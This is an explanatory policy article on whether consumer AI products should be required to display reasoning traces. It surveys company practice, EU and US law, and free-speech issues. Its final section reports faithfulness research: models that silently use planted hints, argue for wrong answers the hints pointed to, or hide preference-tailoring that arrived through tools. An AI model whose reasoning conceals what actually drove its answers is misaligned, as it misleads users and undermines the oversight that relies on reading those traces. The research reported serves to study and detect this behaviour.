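# Should consumer AI products be required to show users their reasoning traces?

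## What a reasoning trace is and what AI products show of it

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that some AI language models write between receiving a question and giving an answer. These models are known as reasoning models, and they run behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some products have displayed the raw trace, exactly as the model produced it. Others display a reasoning summary, a shorter text that a second model usually writes, and some display only the answer. A display requirement would legally oblige companies to show users a raw trace, a summary or some other account of the reasoning.

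### How a model writes a trace

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark, and 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 English words. The model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Each choice depends on all the text so far, so the model can build on intermediate results it has written down. If it has to answer immediately, it has no written results to build on.

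According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a 2025 essay on how AI companies disclose reasoning, researchers at Google Brain and the University of Tokyo found in 2022 that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to questions raised models' scores on mathematics tests by as much as 340%. Developers then trained models to reason this way without the prompt, using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem, a scoring system grades them, and the training process makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely.

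OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first reasoning model, o1, reports that this training teaches the model to write text in which it corrects its own mistakes, breaks hard steps into easier ones and tries another approach when the current one fails. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems with a single attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. o1 was also more accurate when it worked longer on a problem.

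Training that rewards correct answers doesn't specifically reward traces written for a reader. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) explains that the company left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace out of the training that gives Claude its usual manner, because it wanted the model to have as much leeway as possible in reaching an answer. Anthropic warned users that the trace would sound more detached than Claude's replies and would sometimes contain wrong or half-formed ideas. A rule about raw traces would apply to working notes like these, which nobody has edited for an audience.

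The notes can also be very long. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, a model may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one request. At the upper end, the notes would be as long as a short book.

### One question in three forms

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether three people visiting a city for four days should buy day passes at €8 each or a weekly group ticket at €90. The invented texts below show how much can be lost between the raw trace and the answer.

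| Form | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| Raw trace | "3 people, 4 days, €8. 3 × 8 = 24, times 4 = 96. Group ticket is 90, so it wins by 6. Wait, does the group ticket cover three people? User didn't say. Probably, assume yes. Are they travelling on all four days? If they arrive late on day one it's 3 × 3 × 8 = 72 and day passes win. They said four days, go with four. Group ticket." |
| Reasoning summary | "Comparing ticket prices. I worked out the cost of day passes for three people over four days and compared it with the weekly group ticket, which comes out slightly cheaper." |
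| Answer alone | "Buy the weekly group ticket. It costs €90, while day passes would cost you €96." |

The recommendation rests on two guesses that appear in the raw trace: that the group ticket covers three people and that the party will travel on all four days. The summary gives the method but not the guesses, so a family whose flight lands at ten in the evening could open it and still not learn that the recommendation assumes four days of travel. A fuller summary or a better answer could have included both guesses. When OpenAI launched o1, it said it was teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in the answer, partly to make up for hiding the trace.

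### How companies make a summary

The reasoning model writes its trace as usual. A second model, often working while the first is still writing, turns the trace into a shorter version, which the product displays. Companies differ in what they have the second model do with the text.

In February 2025, OpenAI expanded the summaries of its o3-mini model's reasoning. According to *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025), a company representative said that a processing step simplifies complicated explanations, removes unsafe ones and translates the result into the user's language. The representative also said the raw trace would stay hidden because it is hard to understand. Google's *Gemini 2.5* describes organizing the model's raw thoughts under headers, with key details and a note of any tools the model used, such as a web search.

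Anthropic uses one model to answer the question and another to summarize the reasoning trace, according to *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation. The answering model never receives the summary. Google's summary is also produced after the fact and has no effect on the answer, as a member of the Gemini team explained in *Massive Regression*, a 2025 thread on the company's developer forum. A developer can therefore lengthen, shorten or drop the summary without making the answers worse. For the same reason, a summary can misreport the trace without any sign of the mistake in the answer.

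A user who did not know about the second model could easily mistake some summaries for the raw trace. OpenAI's guide includes a sample for the question of what the capital of France is. The answer is six words long, while the summary is about 75 words, written in the first person, and includes a remark that it might be nice to add a hint of the city's charm.

Summaries can also vary in detail between one company's products. In July 2026 users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, complained in a forum thread, *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, that the summaries had disappeared. One of them sent the same puzzle about weighing twelve coins to the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, through Codex and through OpenAI's paid developer interface, asking for a detailed summary each time. Codex returned five headings, such as "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle". The developer interface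 returned whole paragraphs about what the model was trying to work out. This is a single user's comparison, but it matters for drafting a law, because one that required only "a summary" would arguably accept the five headings.

### How display practice changed

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and said in the same post that it would not show users the raw trace. It named user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace as factors in the decision, but explained only the last in much detail. OpenAI hoped to read the traces for warning signs, for instance that the model was manipulating a user. It argued that this would work only if the model was free to write its thoughts in unaltered form, so it could not train the trace to follow its policies or to please users. A trace without that training may contain text a company would not want customers to see, and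 OpenAI said it did not want to make such a trace directly visible to users.

ChatGPT users got a summary instead. Developers who paid to use o1 in their own software got no summary, although OpenAI charged them for every hidden token. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, read "competitive advantage" as a wish to stop rivals from training their own models on the traces, a practice called distillation. As a developer, he called it "a big step backwards" to pay for a complex request and have key details of its handling hidden from him. Jackson reported that OpenAI also threatened to ban users who tried to trick o1 into revealing its full reasoning.

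DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, instead showed the entire trace to every user. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, the feature was very popular and put pressure on Western developers to show more of their models' reasoning. On 5 February, Google brought its reasoning model 2.0 Flash Thinking to the Gemini app, as reported in Mezha's *Google launches new versions of Gemini including a thinking model* (2025). Google's *Access the latest 2.0 experimental models in the Gemini app* described the visible thought process as a way for users to see why the model had responded as it did and what it had assumed. Within days, OpenAI introduced fuller summaries for o3-mini. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, had written on Reddit that showing everything would lead to distillation by competitors, but that "power users" at least wanted to see it.

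When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, it showed users the raw trace, which made it more open than OpenAI and the other large American companies. It called the feature a research preview. One reason it gave was trust, since people who can watch the model work may find its answers easier to understand and check. Another was that contradictions between a model's trace and its answer had already helped Anthropic's researchers spot possible deception. But the company said it did not know whether the trace reflected what really went on in the model, and it thought malicious users might study traces to find ways around Claude's safeguards. In rare cases, where the trace touched on subjects such as weapons or child safety, the product cut it short and displayed a notice that the rest was unavailable.

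The preview lasted about three months. Anthropic released its Claude 4 models on 22 May 2025 and switched to summaries, which it said would "preserve visibility for users while better securing our models", according to Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025). Under the first version of the policy, a smaller model would condense only the longest traces, about 5% of them, and the rest were short enough to display in full, according to Anthropic's *Claude 4*. Developers who needed raw traces could ask Anthropic's sales team for access.

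Google made a similar change in the same week. On 23 May 2025, *Gemini API I/O updates* (Basu Mallick, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) announced that summaries would replace raw traces in AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers. Google had removed raw traces from its developer interface some months earlier. Developers protested, and a member of the Gemini team, replying in the *Massive Regression* thread, accepted that some uses require raw traces and said Google could explore bringing them back to AI Studio. The same person defended summaries in the consumer app, saying that only a very small percentage of its users read the thoughts or ever would, but gave no figure. They also expected that raw traces might one day become "a critical requirement of all AI systems", as models take more actions while reasoning.

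Within nine months, the large American companies went from hiding traces to showing more of them, and Anthropic and Google then returned to summaries. The models wrote traces throughout, and the companies changed only what users saw.

### What products show in late 2026

Since then the default has moved further towards showing nothing, at least in developer interfaces, or APIs. Other companies' software uses these to send requests to a model, and many consumer products depend on them. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* already listed one model, Claude Mythos Preview, that returned no reasoning text unless the developer asked for a summary. By late November the same default applied to Claude Opus 4.7 and every later model on Anthropic's list, including Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic recommends this setting for applications that do not show reasoning to their users, because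 the answer starts to appear sooner. Anthropic bills for the full trace whether or not it returns any of the text.

No setting returns the raw trace any longer. Developers instead receive an encrypted copy of the full trace, which they cannot read. Their software sends it back with the next message so that the model can continue from where it left off. Asking Claude to write out its reasoning in the answer may not work either, because several recent models can refuse requests to extract it.

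These limits also apply to any product that someone else builds on the model. A company that makes a homework helper with Claude cannot show pupils the raw trace, so a legal duty that applied only to that company could make it show a summary at most. The company could show the full trace if the helper ran on an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the model's parameters for others to run. OpenAI offers such models under the name gpt-oss, and these give full access to the trace, as a user pointed out in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

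Reasoning traces have also become harder to separate from answers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, can begin its answer while it is still thinking or using tools and add further findings as it goes. With GPT-6 Pro, several agents can work on parts of a task at once, and users can follow their progress and open each finished part to see what the agent did. Claude models may also reason between tool uses. A definition that covered only text written before the answer would miss some of this material.

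The table shows what the main products display. The evidence for the developer interfaces is recent and comes from the companies' own documentation. The evidence for the chat apps is thinner. It consists of user reports about ChatGPT's side panel under GPT-5.6, the 2025 forum post about Gemini, and Guideflow's third-party Claude tutorial, *How to view Claude’s thought process in extended thinking mode*. The DeepSeek entry describes R1 in 2025.

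| Product | By default | On request | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT app | Answer | Side panel with thinking stages, searches and tool use (GPT-5.6); work of each agent (GPT-6 Pro) | User reports, 2026; OpenAI, October 2026 |
| OpenAI developer interface | Answer and a count of reasoning tokens | Summary, never the raw trace (open-weight models excepted) | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| Claude app | Answer with a closed "Thinking" section | Summary, when the user opens the section | Guideflow, undated |
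| Claude developer interface | Answer and an encrypted trace; a summary as well on some older models | Summary, never the raw trace | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Gemini app | Answer and a summary | No raw trace | *Massive Regression*, 2025 |
| Gemini developer interface | Answer | Summary | Google's *Gemini thinking*, October 2026 |
| DeepSeek app | Raw trace and answer | Nothing further | *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, 2025 |

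## What a requirement would be for, and what the law already asks

Companies made all of these display choices themselves and can reverse them, as Anthropic and Google did in 2025. A legislator who wants to take that choice away must first decide what the text is for. Someone checking a chatbot's travel advice and someone disputing a refused loan need different information, so a rule written for one may be of little use to the other.

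### Five purposes for a display

The most obvious purpose is to help users judge whether an answer is right. A display does this if it shows the weak points of an answer, such as the guess that a group ticket covers three people, and is short enough that people read it. Users should then catch more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, argues that people increasingly need to be able to examine how a model reached its conclusion because they already use language models to assist lawyers, advise doctors and make major decisions in their own lives.

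The essay, however, proposes graduated access. Businesses that use AI for critical work would see full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators could audit the decisions of high-risk systems. The essay describes full disclosure to everyone, as with DeepSeek's R1, as unnecessary. A law covering every consumer chatbot would therefore go well beyond the essay's recommendations.

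Another purpose is to reveal influences that the user can't see. A business that builds a shopping assistant normally gives the model a system prompt, standing instructions that come before the customer's messages. Suppose an electronics shop uses its system prompt to tell the model to favour the shop's own brand. A customer asks for the best headphones under €100, and the assistant recommends the own-brand pair and gives good reasons. The raw trace might contain the line "shop wants own brand first, lead with those".

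A display protects this customer only if the model writes the influence down whenever it matters and any summary keeps it. Models don't always write down what influenced them, and the shop could add an instruction never to mention the preference. A trace may still reveal manipulation, as OpenAI hoped o1's would. But a legislator worried about sellers could require the shop to disclose the instruction that set the preference, which would work whatever the model wrote.

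A display might also help a person contest a decision. A rejected loan applicant needs to know which of their data counted and what would have changed the result, and the reasons they are given must be the ones that produced the decision. But the applicant is often not the product's user. If a bank employee asks an AI model to assess the application, a display requirement would show the trace to the employee, while the applicant would receive only a letter. The main support for this purpose comes from data protection and credit law, which give rights to the person affected by a decision, whether or not they used the product.

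Willison complained in 2024 about o1's hidden tokens, partly because developers could not use them to check their bills. He reported that OpenAI advised developers to budget around 25,000 of these tokens for prompts that would benefit from its new models. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost 25 cents a request, or $2,500 a day for a business sending 10,000 such requests daily.

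The business could count the tokens itself if it had the raw trace. It couldn't do so from a summary, because 75 words can stand for 200 tokens or 20,000. Providing a token count would be simpler than providing the trace, if somebody can check the count. Most people who use a chat app pay a flat monthly fee or nothing, so the billing argument supports a rule for developer interfaces much better than a rule for consumer products.

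Finally, disclosure could make companies answerable to the public. Researchers, journalists and regulators might want to know whether a chatbot gives some groups worse medical advice, or how often it recommends its owner's services. They need a large, representative set of raw traces and answers to find out, and the right to publish their findings. Screenshots that users choose to post are not a representative sample. Audit access, which lets a regulator or an approved examiner read raw traces that the public does not see, suits this purpose better.

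Public display has one advantage over audit access: outsiders don't need the company's permission to look. Anyone could study the traces R1 displayed. When companies show only summaries, outsiders have to trust them that the summaries match the traces. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, outsiders had no tools to check this in 2025.

Showing ordinary users text when the answer arrives matters most for judging answers and spotting hidden influences. Existing law has concentrated instead on contesting decisions, and for that purpose it describes in some detail what a good explanation looks like.

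### Explanation rights in the European Union

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The right mainly concerns decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A chatbot's advice on train tickets is well outside its scope.

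The leading ruling on what this information must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her showed very good credit. The administrative court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information did not match the facts.

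The Vienna court appointed an expert, who wanted CK to receive much more: the mathematical formula behind her score, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. To let her check all this, the expert would also have given her a list of scores the same method had produced in the six months before and after hers. This is fairly close to what supporters of raw traces want, which is the working itself and enough material for an outsider to verify it.

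The Court of Justice chose a different standard. A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula does not meet this duty, nor does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company must still meet the duty if its system is complicated. The judges suggested that for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. To invent an example, CK might learn that she would have got the phone if she had lived at the same address for three more years.

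The case was about a scoring formula, so it applies to language models only by analogy. By that analogy, a bank that answered a customer's request with forty pages of a model's raw reasoning trace would probably fail the test, even if every line were accurate. A reasoning summary is closer to the right length, but it too has to describe what was "actually applied". It may fail to do so if the trace doesn't reflect what determined the decision, or if the summary misrepresents the trace. A short, readable explanation can still be wrong. CK's, for example, fitted a different result from the one she received.

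Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that trade secrets excused it from telling CK more. Austrian law supported the company, since it generally denied people access to their data where access would endanger a business secret. The Court of Justice rejected that general exclusion. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. That decision should not leave the person with no information at all. A display requirement could adopt the same compromise, with a plain explanation going to the individual and disputed details to an official who is bound to secrecy.

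The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds three relevant duties. An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus changed several of the Act's deadlines in July 2026.

| Article | Who receives something | What they receive | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Businesses and public bodies that use a high-risk AI system | Instructions, and a system transparent enough for them to interpret its output | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
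| 50 | People who talk to a chatbot or come across AI-made content | Notice that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious; marks and labels on certain content | 2 August 2026, with a grace period to 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems |
| 86 | People whom a decision based on certain high-risk systems seriously and adversely affects | A clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Disputable, but of little practical use before 2 December 2027 |

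High-risk systems include those used for hiring, education and credit assessment. The deadline for this group moved from August 2026 to December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. An ordinary chatbot that helps with recipes and homework is not in this group. The act's general starting date, 2 August 2026, did not change, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), and this makes it unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The general date arguably covers the article because it is not in the chapter on high-risk systems. But the article protects people only against decisions that involve high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the provisions that define the legal framework for those systems to 2027 or 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

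None of the three articles mentions reasoning traces. Article 13 doesn't specify a method of compliance, so a company selling a hiring tool might offer traces to employers as one way to meet it. Article 50 applies to consumer chatbots and requires only that users be told they are talking to a machine. Article 86 comes closest to requiring an explanation of an individual result, but the duty falls on the organisation that made the decision, such as a bank, rather than the company that built the model.

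### Credit denials and deceptive displays in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that turn an applicant down to give the specific main reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, which fills in the details, a lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

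Much as in Europe, the applicant gets a few true reasons rather than the lender's working. Suppose a reasoning model goes through eleven features of an application, returns to some of them, and recommends refusal. If the lender attached that trace to its letter, the applicant would have to guess which features had mattered. And if something missing from the trace had influenced the recommendation, the notice would be false even with the whole trace attached.

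A broader rule, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, prohibits deceptive business practices and applies to products that display reasoning voluntarily. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do.

A chat app might have a panel labelled "Thinking" that reads "I compared prices at three pharmacies" when the model checked only one. A reasonable customer would take this as a record of what happened and might buy medicine because of it. The FTC would have a fairly straightforward case against the company. A note on a help page saying that a second model writes the panel would probably not protect the company, because the FTC considers the overall impression a product makes, and few customers read help pages.

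A case would be harder to bring against a company whose panel reported the trace accurately if the trace left out what determined the answer. The company could reply that it had promised to show what the model wrote and had done so. Much would then depend on the panel's label, because the company would be claiming more by calling it "How I reached this answer" than by calling it "Notes written before answering".

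Deception law therefore lets regulators act against misleading summaries without a new statute. It can't easily make a company show reasoning, since a company that displays only the answer makes no claim about how the model got there. It may even encourage companies to avoid the risk of a misleading reasoning panel by removing the panel, which a display requirement would forbid.

### State laws, federal bills and China

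California has passed more AI transparency law than any other state, but most of it does not concern reasoning traces. Its AI Transparency Act requires large providers to mark the images, video and audio their systems generate and to offer a free tool for detecting them, but it does not apply to text. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups SB 53 with newer laws in New York and Illinois, which also deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

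Of California's rules, its privacy regulations come closest to requiring explanations of individual results. From January 2027, a business that uses automated technology in place of human judgment for significant decisions, such as those on loans, jobs or housing, must explain on request the logic of the technology and how it used the person's data to produce an output. Like the GDPR, the regulations give people a right to contest decisions but do not cover ordinary chatbot conversations.

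*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models that were under discussion in Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

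The comparison mentions no duty to show users a model's reasoning in any of the three. The more detailed documents on the FRONTIER Act also suggest no such duty, though they date from July and the bill has changed since. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model, covering its capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risks, and could black out trade secrets. A display requirement would instead produce a reasoning trace for every answer. The bill also addresses harms on a different scale. Its July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

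These bills are more relevant to audit access. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would make developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years hire a licensed outside examiner. The examiner could see unredacted materials and records at any time. These could plausibly include raw traces, although the summary does not mention them. Evaluators working inside a company under the SAFE AI Act might also read traces.

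Supporters of a display requirement could still try to add one to the SAFE AI Act. When the sponsors published their outline in November, Representative Don Beyer invited further feedback from experts, as quoted in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors promised "increased transparency" from leading AI companies, but they were referring to safety frameworks and incident reports. Even if Congress adopted the draft with a display clause, the clause might not take effect for 18 months, the delay that Hashim and colleagues note for most of the draft's measures.

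Chinese law did not require DeepSeek to show R1's traces. The country's 2023 rules on generative AI call in general terms for providers to make their services more transparent, and for them to explain their training data and algorithms to regulators who ask. Rules that took effect in September 2025 require labels on AI-generated content. China's personal information law also lets people demand an explanation when an automated decision has a major effect on their interests, much as the GDPR does.

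None of these laws and bills in the EU, the United States or China would require a chat product to show users its reasoning. State legislatures consider so many AI bills that one may contain such a requirement, but the main frameworks do not. Anyone drafting one would have little precedent, and the nearest models would be the credit and data protection rules.

### Whether the First Amendment would allow it

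In the United States, a company could also challenge a display requirement as a violation of free speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually examine compelled speech strictly, but they are more lenient about disclosures in commerce. The leading case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require the missing information, which it described as "purely factual and uncontroversial".

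Under *Zauderer*, such a requirement stands if it is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Some appeals courts have since accepted other aims. In 2014, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld country-of-origin labels for meat, although the government was not trying to correct any deception. If a law does not qualify for this lenient review, the government must meet a much harder test by showing that the disclosure serves an important interest and is suitably tailored to it.

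Much therefore depends on whether a trace of doubtful faithfulness counts as purely factual. A government defending the law would argue that it does, because the company has to publish only a record of text that nobody disputes its product generated. On this view, whether the text is good reasoning, or the real cause of the answer, is a separate question. A cockpit recording is likewise a fact about the flight even if the pilots said things that were wrong. The law could address any misunderstanding by requiring a caption: "The model wrote this text before answering. It may not show why the model gave this answer."

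The company would answer that ordinary users will read the trace as an explanation, whatever the caption, and that the government is forcing it to present as fact something it does not believe. It is hard to call an explanation purely factual when the company giving it doesn't know whether it is true, as Anthropic admitted about Claude's trace in 2025. The Supreme Court has also become stricter about the limits of *Zauderer*, which allows lenient review of some required disclosures. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it declined to apply that lenient review to a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but it concerned services the clinics did not provide, and abortion was a controversial subject.

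A reasoning trace is about the company's own product, so *NIFLA* is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Some traces will touch on abortion, elections or religion, but the law would treat them the same as a trace about train tickets. The company could make a better argument that its product, unlike a packet of meat, consists of words, and that the rule is like making a newspaper print its reporters' notes beside every article. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, and if they gave it the same protection as a newspaper, *Zauderer* might not apply.

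Requiring summaries is also difficult because somebody has to decide which steps mattered, and a company could argue that the law was compelling its judgment rather than a fact. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court thought this forced them to express opinions on contested subjects. A neutral summary of how a model compared ticket prices is very different from that, but a rule requiring companies to state whether political bias had influenced an answer would be much more similar.

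The government's argument seems stronger if the law requires a raw trace with a caption saying it may not show why the model gave its answer, and the company's seems stronger for any display that the law describes as the reason for the answer. But that caption gives users less reason to judge the answer by the trace, and the government must still justify the burden on the company, including the possible loss of trade secrets. In *NIFLA*, the Court also struck down a notice requirement for unlicensed clinics, partly because California had shown only a hypothetical harm. A legislature defending a display requirement would want evidence that users can learn something true from traces about how the model reached its answer.

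## Whether traces and summaries report how an answer was reached

A raw reasoning trace may leave out something that determined the answer. If the product shows a summary instead, the second model that writes it may drop or distort what the trace contained. A model can also work through steps of a problem without writing them down, and neither a raw trace nor a summary can show those steps.

### Tests with planted hints

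Nobody can yet read a model's internal calculations well enough to fully explain why it gave an answer. Researchers therefore test whether a trace reports what influenced the answer by adding a possible influence to the prompt and looking for it in the trace. In an April 2025 test, Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A or an answer placed in the question's metadata. If a model used the hint, the researchers checked whether its trace mentioned the hint.

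Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. For a group of more worrying hints, including one that told the model it had gained unauthorized access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left the hint out were longer on average than traces that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic also trained models on questions with hints pointing to wrong answers and rewarded them for choosing those answers. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint in their traces less than 2% of the time. In many traces, they argued for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, a medical question about what raises cancer risk came with a hint pointing to fish, and the model argued at length for fish in its trace. Someone who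 read that trace to check the answer would probably become more confident in a false claim.

Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was contrived and that the questions were easy enough to answer without a trace. It suggested that on harder tasks a model might be unable to avoid writing down its real reasoning. The quiz results gave little support for this, since faithfulness was lower on the harder questions.

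These figures are out of date, since the models are from early 2025. Other tests have produced very different numbers even for the same model. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that R1 described the influence of a professor's opinion 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured 74.8% for R1 across several types of hint. Young used more explicit hints than Anthropic and a broader definition of a mention, and DeepSeek's model may have changed between the two tests.

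Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. The share of traces that acknowledged an influential hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not reliably better. One AI grader judged 69.7% of all the affected traces faithful, while a combination of keyword matching and other AI graders judged 82.6% of the same traces faithful. If a law required 80% faithfulness, these models as a group would pass under the second grading method but fail under the first.

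How often traces acknowledged a hint also depended on its type: 79.4% of the time for a supposedly stolen answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and only 35.5% for a claim that the model had previously given the same answer. Users rarely give a chatbot a stolen answer key, but they often tell it what they or somebody else thinks, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to everyday conversations.

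Young's most useful result for supporters of display is a comparison of traces with answers. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A keyword count can't show whether the model relied on the hint or merely noted it, but a user who saw only the answer would usually have had no sign that the hint existed.

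### Influences that arrive through tools

In these tests, the hint came with the question, where the user could see it. Many chatbots now also search the web, read a user's email or look up notes from earlier conversations. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traces report influences from such sources.

They wrote scenarios that invite the model to take a side, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and told the model about the user's leanings. In one version, this information was in the user's message. In another, a tool returned the same text, as if the model had looked it up. The researchers then checked whether the answer followed the user's preference and whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. This test is stricter than Young's keyword count because a trace that only mentioned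 the preference did not pass.

For all 15 open-weight models tested, traces recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Traces also recorded the decision less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when it received a plain summary.

A low recording rate matters less if the model seldom follows the preference in the first place, so the researchers also calculated how often a user would get a tailored answer with no record of the tailoring:

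unrecorded tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose traces record the decision)

If half of all answers follow the preference and 60% of those answers' traces record the decision, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) are tailored without a record. The share of answers tailored without a record was higher for tools on every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

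A law requiring companies to instruct their models to report every influence might not fix this. Gema and colleagues instructed models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. The difference in reporting between tools and user messages shrank on seven models and grew on four. On four of those seven, it shrank mainly because traces became worse at reporting preferences in the user's own message. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning did not reliably help either.

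Both 2026 studies used open-weight models. Outsiders using the normal interfaces can't repeat them on the hidden traces of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, so the public largely depends on the companies' own tests of the most widely used chatbots.

### Why some researchers reject traces as explanations

Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a trace is a faithful explanation only if its steps are sound, the steps caused the answer, and the trace leaves out no relevant cause. One way to test whether a statement in the trace caused the answer is to replace it with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the statement was not a reason for it.

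Traces can fail these conditions even when the answer is right. In one of the paper's examples, a model works out the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres. In the trace, it wrongly gives the longest side as 16, then later adds the correct length, 13, without noting the correction. Following the written steps would give 33, but the model answers 30, so some calculation missing from the trace must have produced the 13.

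Researchers also tracked the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the one. This shows that a model can describe a correct and familiar method that it did not use, although the description came after the answer and so was not a reasoning trace.

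Barez and colleagues think traces are still useful for communication, since people can use them to check steps and find errors. But they object to treating a trace as sufficient evidence of how the model works. They estimate that almost a quarter of 1,000 recent papers involving traces treat them this way, which suggests that specialists make this mistake as well as ordinary users.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, go further and object to calling the text "thinking". DeepSeek had highlighted an "aha moment" in R1's traces, as though the model had suddenly understood something. A person who says "aha" may be reporting a change of mind that has already happened, but the authors argue that nothing changes in R1 from one step to the next except that the text gets one word longer.

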